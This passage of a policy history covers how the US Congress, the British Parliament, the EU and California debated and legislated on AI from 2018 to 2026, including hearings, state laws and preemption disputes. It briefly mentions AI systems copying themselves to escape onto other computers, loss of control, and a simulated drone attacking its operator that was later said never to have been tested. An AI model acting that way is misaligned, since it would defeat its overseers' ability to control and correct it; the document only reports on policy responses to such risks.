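Another House committee, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, held a hearing devoted to general AI on 26 June. The transcript was published as *Artificial Intelligence With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2018). Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican, opened by quoting Musk and asking whether people might lose control of machines they had made. She called the idea far-fetched but noted that serious scientists were discussing it, then turned to her constituents' concerns about cybersecurity,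 privacy and jobs.

Brockman testified again, and his view had changed since 2016. He told the committee that the computing power behind the largest AI systems had doubled every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase, and that he expected such growth to last at least five more years. He thought nobody could tell whether this would be enough for general AI or confidently rule it out. He described the main danger as very rapid change, in which machines might pursue badly specified goals, criminals might take control of them, or the economy might grow without improving anyone's life.

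Daniel Lipinski, an Illinois Democrat, asked why this differed from the view of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Its chief scientist, Tim Persons, replied that many experts were mildly sceptical, because human intelligence was hard to copy and nobody had properly defined it. The research group Epoch AI later estimated a doubling about every six months, so Brockman's projection was too steep, but his broader point held up better than the scepticism.

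Brockman wanted governments to measure progress in AI and start building international cooperation. He warned in his written testimony that a military race could push countries to use general AI before checking that it was safe. Later Randy Weber, a Texas Republican, asked the three witnesses for a yes or no on whether losing dominance in AI would put America in a really bad spot. All three, including Brockman, said yes, which on its own gave members a reason to race.

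### France and Germany

The French parliament's science office began its inquiry after the Senate's economic affairs committee requested one in early 2016. Claude de Ganay, a deputy, and Dominique Gillot, a senator, published a report in March 2017 whose title called for AI that was controlled, useful and "demystified". They worried about opaque algorithms and dependence on American companies, and advised against heavy legal limits on research. They regarded fears of machines taking over as a distraction from what existing systems did. A year later Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote a second report at the prime minister's request, and President Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI.

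Germany's Bundestag set up a commission of inquiry in June 2018, after the new coalition government made AI a priority to keep up with America and China. It had the same form as the commission that studied expert systems in the 1980s, with 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. After two years, it produced a report of about 800 pages on the economy, public administration, health, work, transport and the media. The commission's ideal was "human-centred" AI, and it dealt almost entirely with existing systems.

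### Facial recognition

Discrimination by computers became a major subject in Congress in 2019, partly because researchers had measured it. Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, had tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program misclassified about 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. In another test, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots.

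The House oversight committee held hearings on facial recognition in May and June 2019 and in January 2020. Buolamwini testified at the first, eight days after San Francisco banned its agencies from using the technology. Elijah Cummings, the Democratic chairman, and Jim Jordan, the leading Republican, rarely agreed at the time, but both were alarmed that police could search millions of driving licence photographs without anyone having voted to allow it. Members of both parties discussed a moratorium.

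Congress did not pass a bill to restrict facial recognition. Representative Elijah Cummings, who had chaired House hearings on the technology, died in October 2019, and the pandemic soon displaced most other business. Democrats were also mainly concerned about racial errors and Republicans about surveillance, so a more accurate program would address the Democrats' objection but worsen the Republicans'. The broader Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced in 2019, would have required large companies to check their systems for bias, but it did not reach a vote either.

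### China and the defence bill

Congress was much quicker to legislate about competition. In August 2018 the annual defence authorisation law created the 15-member National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and several other members worked for technology companies that stood to gain from federal spending. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had to sue before the commission opened its records and meetings to the public.

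The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era," its leaders wrote. The commission recommended raising civilian spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and subsidising chip manufacturing. It opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons because it expected that Russia and China would probably cheat. It also asked the president to affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, similar to what Congress had required for missile defence in 1987.

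The defence authorisation law for 2021 included some of the commission's earlier proposals and the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. President Trump vetoed the bill over the names of military bases and the legal protections of social media companies, objections that had little to do with its AI provisions. Both houses overrode the veto, with the Senate voting on 1 January 2021. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year since 1961, and a sponsor who attaches a bill to one avoids having to find floor time for it.

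The National AI Initiative Act's first stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research. It set up a White House office to coordinate the agencies and authorised a little over $6 billion across five years, most of it for the National Science Foundation, though later Congresses still had to appropriate the money. The act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. It created an advisory committee with a subgroup on law enforcement, which covers bias in facial recognition among other subjects. The act contains no provision on superintelligence or loss of control.

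The Congressional Research Service's overview of AI legislation lists several smaller laws around it:

| Law | Date | Main AI provision |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Government Act of 2020 | December 2020 | Guidance for agencies on using AI, including how to find and reduce discrimination |
| CHIPS and Science Act | August 2022 | Research programmes and standards work, alongside about $52 billion for the chip industry |
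| AI Training Act | October 2022 | Training for federal purchasing staff on the benefits and risks of AI |
| Advancing American AI Act | December 2022 | Inventories of AI uses and pilot projects in agencies |

These laws mostly gave instructions to the government, and none restricted what a private company could build. The government did not carry out some of the instructions for years. For example, the White House budget office was required to give agencies the guidance on discrimination by the autumn of 2021 but did not issue it until March 2024.

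### The European Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that would bind companies, on 21 April 2021. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had promised AI legislation when she took office in 2019. The proposal sorted AI systems by use. It would ban a few, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and would ban police from using live facial recognition in public places except for certain serious purposes. It classed uses in hiring, schools, credit, policing and border control as high-risk, and would require the makers of those systems to test them, document them and use suitable data. Companies that broke the bans could be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

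This approach suited the problem of discrimination well, because an unfair hiring program harms particular people in a particular place. EU lawyers could also borrow from existing product safety rules. The proposal required that a person be able to stop a high-risk system with a button or similar means. But the drafters assumed that every system had an intended purpose, and a program that can do many tasks does not have one. Governments began to discuss such general-purpose systems in late 2021. The first compromise text would largely have exempted their makers, but the final act of 2024 covered these systems at length.

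### GPT-2, GPT-3 and the missing clause

Brockman had mentioned in June 2018 that OpenAI had trained a neural network on 7,000 books. This was the first GPT, the ancestor of ChatGPT, and nobody on the committee asked about it. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Many researchers thought this was a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

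In Congress, GPT-2 became part of the debate on deepfakes, which are convincing fake video, images and sound. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, testified to the House intelligence committee in June 2019, a few weeks after a doctored video had made Nancy Pelosi, the House speaker, appear drunk. That December Congress ordered intelligence reports on foreign deepfakes and a prize for detecting them, and a year later it told two science agencies to support research on deepfakes. The later law is named after generative adversarial networks, the leading technique for faking images at the time, which newer methods had begun to replace by 2022.

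GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and could write passable essays, answer questions and produce simple computer code. It impressed researchers and some journalists, but most people could not try it because OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. Although it was the most important advance of the period, it had no visible effect on how much time Congress spent on AI. According to the AI Index, fewer witnesses testified to Congress about AI in 2021–22 than in the two years before, partly because of the pandemic.

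Members passed little about long-term risk even though they had raised it at many of these hearings. Witnesses told them it was decades away, and the Lords and the Hurd and Kelly inquiry then defined AI as the narrow systems in use, which left the subject out of their reports. Comstock's constituents were not asking about it. People who took the risk seriously, such as Brockman, asked for measurement and cooperation but did not propose a rule for Congress to enact. By contrast, campaigners against facial recognition brought error rates and a draft ban, and people worried about China could propose a budget and put it in an annual bill.

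How much a provision demanded also mattered. Spending to compete with a rival country pleased the agencies and companies that received the money, and guidance on bias cost companies nothing. A serious rule on superhuman AI would have had to limit research that both parties wanted to speed up. Britain's government could say in its National AI Strategy of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of general AI seriously, because the statement committed it to very little.

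One American law did address long-term risk at the end of the period, though it required little of the government. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who had sat beside Cruz at the 2016 hearing, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. It requires the government to assess dangers that could set back or end human civilisation, including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "emerging technologies". Congress put it into that year's defence bill, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2022, just over three weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

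## November 2022 to 2024: ChatGPT and the first broad debate on advanced AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It ran on an improved version of GPT-3, but it was free and gave fluent answers to anyone with a web browser, so legislators could try it themselves. On 25 January 2023, Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, read the House a short speech that ChatGPT had written. The next day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had drafted. The number of witnesses testifying to Congress about AI rose about sevenfold in 2023.

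Also on 25 January, soon after ChatGPT's release, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held a session on AI governance. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists the Oxford professor Michael Osborne and a doctoral student, Michael Cohen, as the first witnesses. Cohen told the committee that AI more capable than people "could kill everyone".

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, which was more powerful than ChatGPT's first version. Technology leaders and researchers responded with an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on anything stronger (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate that May.

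### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on AI with a speech that ChatGPT had written and that a program trained on his floor speeches read in his voice. According to the committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he then asked what would have happened if the fake speech had endorsed Vladimir Putin.

Altman asked for regulation. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted two or three specific rules in plain English, and Altman gave him three:

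- a new agency that would license any model above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away
- safety tests before release, including whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers
- audits by independent experts

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked which models such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest measure was the amount of computing power used in training, but he would prefer a list of abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for small companies and independent researchers. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for international oversight.

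The other two witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longstanding critic of the AI industry's methods, supported it and wanted AI systems to pass a safety review before release, as new drugs must. Christina Montgomery of IBM thought Congress should regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, saw a problem with IBM's approach because the same program can be used to write a joke or to help with election fraud.

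Senators worried mostly about harms they could already picture. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the ranking Republican, worried that companies or foreign governments would use AI to predict and manipulate voters. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had asked ChatGPT to write a tweet about queues at a polling station, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked how OpenAI would pay the musicians whose songs it used to train its models. Cory Booker of New Jersey was concerned about the power of a few large companies.

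Members of both parties compared AI with social media. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress had left social media companies alone while they grew, and many senators blamed that inaction for bullying, child exploitation and election interference. "We failed to seize that moment," Blumenthal said. The comparison was a good argument for acting early, but it also led senators to think of AI mainly as a source of harmful content. Altman told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was a tool for one user at a time and needed a different response. Marcus said that generating content was fundamentally different from reproducing it, which is also a reason to doubt that Section 230 covers chatbots.

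The hearing spent a few minutes on long-term risk. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear, and Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Kennedy was blunter, asking the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could kill everyone. Near the end, Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman thought the focus on current risks was appropriate but also wanted time for long-term risks, because more capable systems might not be very far away.

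The senators also saw weaknesses in the idea of a new agency. Hawley said that companies usually capture the agencies meant to watch them, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Blumenthal warned that the companies would outmatch an agency that lacked money and scientists. Marcus added that rules only large firms could afford to follow might shut out their competitors.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a joint framework that included licences for the most advanced models and a right to sue. It never became law. That December Hawley asked the Senate to pass a short bill denying AI companies the protection of Section 230, and Ted Cruz blocked it. Altman's position changed. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Transcript* that, two years after the hearing, he and other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach.

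### A study of the six hearings

The subcommittee held five more "Oversight of AI" hearings by September 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of their testimony by the assumptions about AI they expressed.

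Leach found three assumptions that company witnesses promoted and senators adopted. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman had said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. The second was that nobody could stop AI. Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Blumenthal compared the industry to a gold rush and did not expect a pause. The third, which Leach called "AI nationalism", was that American companies were building technology that served American values and that they had to stay ahead of China.

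The study is useful for understanding how these beliefs limited the options that senators considered, especially a pause, but it is weaker evidence that the beliefs came from companies. Senators had talked about a race with foreign rivals since 1983, and economic rivalry with China gave them their own reasons for such beliefs. Leach also chose representative quotations without counting how often each theme appeared, and does not report having a second reader check how they were sorted.

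Leach also counts the witnesses inconsistently, writing that industry supplied ten of 16 participants when the study's own table lists 21. Eight of those 21 worked only for technology companies, and the total reaches 13 if it includes academics with industry ties and former employees. Leach presents Altman's wish to protect small companies and researchers as a case for "unfettered" development, but Altman said it while explaining which larger systems the government should license. Leach also assumes that AI can only copy and recombine existing work, which AI's progress had already made hard to defend by 2026.

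The hearings moved towards longer-term risk. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023) reports that Blumenthal said at the second hearing, in July 2023, that the future was "here and now". Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. The sixth hearing, on 17 September 2024, included former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and former OpenAI researcher William Saunders, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Saunders said that general AI might be as little as three years away.

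### The extinction statement and the Commons debate

On 30 May 2023, two weeks after Altman's testimony, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei, Lieu, Geoffrey Hinton and the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in her annual address.

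The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety that autumn. On 29 June the Conservative MP Matt Warman opened a Commons debate by calling it extraordinary that the House had not already had a general debate on "the issue of our age" (Hansard, *Parliamentary Debates*, 2023). However, the Labour MP Darren Jones had raised AI regulation five weeks earlier in the short debate that closes the day's business (House of Commons, *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework*, 2023). Members had also debated information technology in 1980 and 1981, with about as few taking part as in Warman's debate, where nine made speeches.

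Jones spoke mainly about work. He thought AI might threaten the jobs of lawyers, journalists and managers, and asked how the state would support them when unemployment benefits would not cover their mortgages. Dawn Butler, a Labour MP and former programmer, warned about "automating discrimination", for example in police facial recognition, and wanted a digital bill of rights. John Nicolson, of the Scottish National Party, worried that young musicians would sign away their voices for ever.

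Members who mentioned extinction mostly urged calm. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the science committee, noted recent talk of AI killing many people within a couple of years and called for "cool, analytical heads". Warman told the House about a military drone that had attacked its own operator in a simulation, then said that no such test had taken place. Robin Millar, another Conservative, argued that a hostile superintelligence could not appear suddenly because more capable AI needs far more processors. But companies were buying processors very quickly. At the rate Epoch AI has estimated, the computing power used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in about 20 months.

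The minister, Paul Scully, answered demands for legislation by pointing to the summit and praising the flexibility of the government's March white paper. The white paper relied on existing regulators. The House then agreed, without a vote, that it had "considered artificial intelligence".

In July the Lords debated a motion on "advanced artificial intelligence" and its risks, according to the House of Lords Library (2023). Clark's committee published an interim report in August with twelve challenges for the government. The last was the possible threat to human life, which Clark had not included in his list of challenges in June.

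The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak had said a week earlier that people might lose control of AI in the most extreme cases, but that nobody should lose sleep over it. The government also set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Its tests were voluntary for companies, so Parliament did not have to pass a law.

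### The Lords inquiry and the distraction argument

Some legislators thought Sunak had given extreme risk too much attention. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by the Conservative Baroness Stowell, had started an inquiry into large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in July 2023. It took evidence from 41 expert witnesses, and its specialist adviser was Michael Wooldridge, whom the Lords had relied on in 2018 when they set general AI aside. *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the committee's report, says the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

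The committee distinguished two kinds of extreme risk. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions of pounds in damage, and thought one unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. It called the lack of agreed warning signs an "intelligence blind spot". It therefore wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and said that relying on a few companies' promises would be "naïve". An existential risk would threaten human life worldwide, and the committee called concerns about this exaggerated. International Business Times UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* quotes the committee's conclusion that such risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and "highly likely not within the next decade".

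The committee's three-year forecast was fairly cautious. Its ten-year forecast was much bolder, because it had set out to examine only the next three years and expected large leaps in capability in that time. Its recommendations were better than its forecast, because mandatory tests would be useful whether or not the committee was right about extinction.

Members and witnesses who saw extreme risk as a distraction made three main arguments. Clark and others thought it too speculative to guide policy. Stowell warned, in remarks quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, that caution over "far-off and improbable risks" might make Britain miss an AI gold rush. Civil rights campaigners argued that talk of future superintelligence suited the companies, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from harms such as biased hiring software.

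Supporters of controls on advanced AI mainly replied that preparations take years. Altman agreed with Hirono that Congress could require labels on AI-made images without a licensing system, but said the licences were for much more capable future systems. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both testified in July 2023, also wanted controls in place before such systems arrived. Supporters added that tests, audits and accident reporting would also help with present harms.

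There is little evidence that attention to extreme risk crowded out laws on present harms, though the objectors were right that committee time is limited. Klobuchar's bill on deceptive AI in election advertising cleared its committee in May 2024 but went no further, and Congress passed no rules on extreme risk either.

The government replied to the Lords in May 2024, but the House did not debate the inquiry until 21 November, more than nine months after the report was published. By then Labour was in power and had promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. Lord Kamall, a committee member, told the House that witnesses had warned against treating AI mostly as a safety issue. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, was more worried about the pace of development.

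### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union was the only one of these legislatures to put binding rules on the most powerful models. Its member states agreed their position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and postponed detailed rules for general-purpose systems. The European Parliament added duties for companies that build such models in June 2023.

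In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Negotiators settled the dispute that December after about three days of talks, and Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Under the compromise, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that probably covered only a few models at the time, such as GPT-4. The Commission can change the threshold.

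This was close to the first measure Altman had suggested to Ossoff. The act's explanatory text also mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control, so a major law addressed loss of control, if only briefly. But the act does not require developers to have a licence, and its duties did not take effect until August 2025.

### What Congress did

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, thought ordinary hearings were too slow and senators needed to learn about AI before legislating. Between September and December 2023 he held nine "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 guests. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. When Schumer asked them whether the government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand.

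The forums were closed to the press and the public, and senators could not question the guests directly at the first one. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the secrecy, and Hawley refused to attend what he called a giant cocktail party for big technology companies. Private meetings may let people speak frankly, but they leave voters with no record of what the companies promised or asked for. One of the last forums was about extreme risks.

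In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap based on the forums. Their clearest request was for at least $32 billion a year in civilian AI spending, the figure the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed in 2021. They also asked committees to define general AI better and to assess how likely and how dangerous it was. They left most of the legislation to the committees.

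The House set up a 24-member task force led by Lieu and the California Republican Jay Obernolte. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favoured gradual changes through existing agencies. The report had chapters on subjects from farming to energy, but none on loss of control.

In April 2023 Lieu, Senator Ed Markey and two other members introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear missile without meaningful human control. It followed the idea of the 1987 clause on missile defence. The bill did not pass, but the defence authorisation law of December 2024 includes a weaker statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. Unlike the 1987 clause, the statement does not bar any spending.

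### California's SB 1047

During this period, California's legislature came closer than any other in the United States to enacting a law on catastrophic AI risk. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down fully, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a company whose failures led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage through, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid.

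Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta, Google, OpenAI and many investors opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and that the bill mostly required testing that companies had already promised to do.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. But California's legislature was addressing those subjects in other bills, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed several of them that September.

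Both chambers passed SB 1047 in August by large margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that regulating models based on their size and cost would give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but it better supports covering smaller models than leaving the largest ones without rules.

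## January 2025 to August 2026: state laws, rivalry with China and the first debates on superintelligence

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI safety when he returned to office in January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to drop rules that held back American AI. That February, according to the AI Index, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed at a summit in Paris. Congress still gave AI a great deal of time, and heard 102 witnesses testify about it in 2025. But the main argument in Washington had moved from licences and safety tests for the most powerful models to whether states could regulate AI at all.

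### The ten-year ban on state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to the president's large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The House passed the bill by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, later admitted she had not known the clause was there.

Preemption usually replaces state rules with federal ones, but this clause included no federal rules. Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions affect federal money. Senators therefore tied the ban to subsidies, making certain funds for broadband or AI infrastructure available only to states that did not regulate AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority of large technology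 companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

Supporters argued that differing state laws would slow American firms in their competition with China. Sam Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, told Ted Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led their letter to Congress. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that a handful of Republicans in Congress also objected, citing deepfakes, jobs and states' rights.

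Cruz tried to save the ban with a compromise that would have limited it to five years and exempted some laws, including those protecting children and a Tennessee law against copying musicians' voices (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Critics pointed out that the exempt laws could still be blocked if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated the deal, abandoned it and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it shortly after four in the morning on 1 July.

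The margin makes the ban look less popular among senators than it was. Cruz voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed, and claimed that the compromise would otherwise have "passed easily". Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the entire budget bill, cast the only vote against removal. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, so a few Republican defections were enough to defeat the ban.

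### 150 state laws

The states had many laws to defend. By the AI Index's count, they passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, including 20 in California, 12 in Texas and 10 in New York. Congress passed 25 in the decade to 2025, although the two counts use different methods. The state count includes only laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

The laws also had different aims. Montana's law protects a "right to compute" and limits government restrictions on computing. Texas removed most of the duties on private companies from a broad bill before passing it. In 2024 Colorado enacted rules against discrimination by AI in hiring, housing and medical care, but in 2025 it postponed their main deadlines to mid-2026 because legislators could not agree on how to narrow the rules.

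Among state laws, California's SB 53 went furthest in regulating advanced AI. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. It requires the developers of the largest models to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not include SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and for the ability to shut a model down. New York followed with a similar law that December.

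### The president's order and the search for a bargain

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to get round the Senate's refusal. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies could win only without "cumbersome regulation". It singles out Colorado's law, which it says might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

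Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so the executive order relies on lawsuits and money. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most burdensome ones. States with laws on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband funding. The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres, and how state governments buy and use AI.

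The advisers' framework came out in March 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal group that favours free enterprise. In the same month Blackburn, who had helped to defeat the ban eight months earlier, released a draft bill that would override conflicting state laws. She had always said that Congress should act, and her draft included strict protections for children.

In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a clearer trade on 4 June. Their draft bill would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In return, large developers would have to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to a federal centre with a budget of $100 million a year. This was a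 better offer to the states than the one of 2025 because the override was shorter, left them free to regulate many uses of AI, and replaced the state duties with federal ones.

Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the bipartisan AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Fortune's August commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption might block federal rules that both parties wanted. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of federal bills, listed one enacted law as of 3 August, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them.

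### Rivalry with China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones and cost less. Politicians called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. A House science subcommittee held a hearing on the company on 8 April, and another House subcommittee met on 21 May to discuss whether European and state rules threatened America's lead. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank whose analyst testified at both, concluded that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress. The analyst had a reason to emphasise that concern, because he had urged members to pause state regulation, but later hearings support the conclusion.

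On 14 January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House science committee that AI was central to national competitiveness, according to FABBS's *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America*. At a Senate banking committee hearing in June, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said that no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China in AI. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes support from both parties for keeping the US lead in AI.

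In 1983 fear of Japan gave Congress a reason to spend money and let rival companies pool their research. In 2025 and 2026 private companies were already spending far more than the government, so members treated fear of China mainly as a reason to leave the companies alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, warned against falling behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

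### Chatbots and children

During the fight over the ban, Megan Garcia of Florida was suing the maker of a chatbot that she said had pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to Congress that the ban would let such companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Raine's father and Garcia testified at a Senate hearing that Josh Hawley chaired on 16 September. In October Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors.

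States moved faster. Utah had already required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are machines and barred the sale of users' health data. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide and to provide extra safeguards for minors.

Even the people who wanted to preempt state laws made room for child safety. Cruz's compromise and Trump's order both exempted it. The Obernolte and Trahan draft left children out, but a spokesman for Obernolte told The Daily Signal that separate legislation would cover them (*Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Members could point to named victims and a product to regulate, and hardly anyone was willing to argue against protecting children, whereas campaigners worried about superintelligence had neither advantage.

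### Europe slows down

The EU's first bans under the AI Act took effect in February 2025, and its rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026. European companies asked for a pause. The Commission ruled one out in July 2025 but proposed one on 19 November, mainly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. Under the proposal, the high-risk rules would take effect by December 2027 at the latest, or by August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member governments both took positions in favour of a delay in March 2026.

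The proposal postponed the rules on discrimination and safety in everyday uses but left the duties on the most powerful models in force. Critics who had feared that a focus on extreme risk would draw attention away from present harms could cite the timetable as evidence, although late standards and pressure from business caused the delay.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

The best evidence of how members outside the specialist committees talked about AI comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a study of 1,514,950 floor speeches made between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of Argentina and the United States. It covers only lower or single chambers and excludes procedural remarks.

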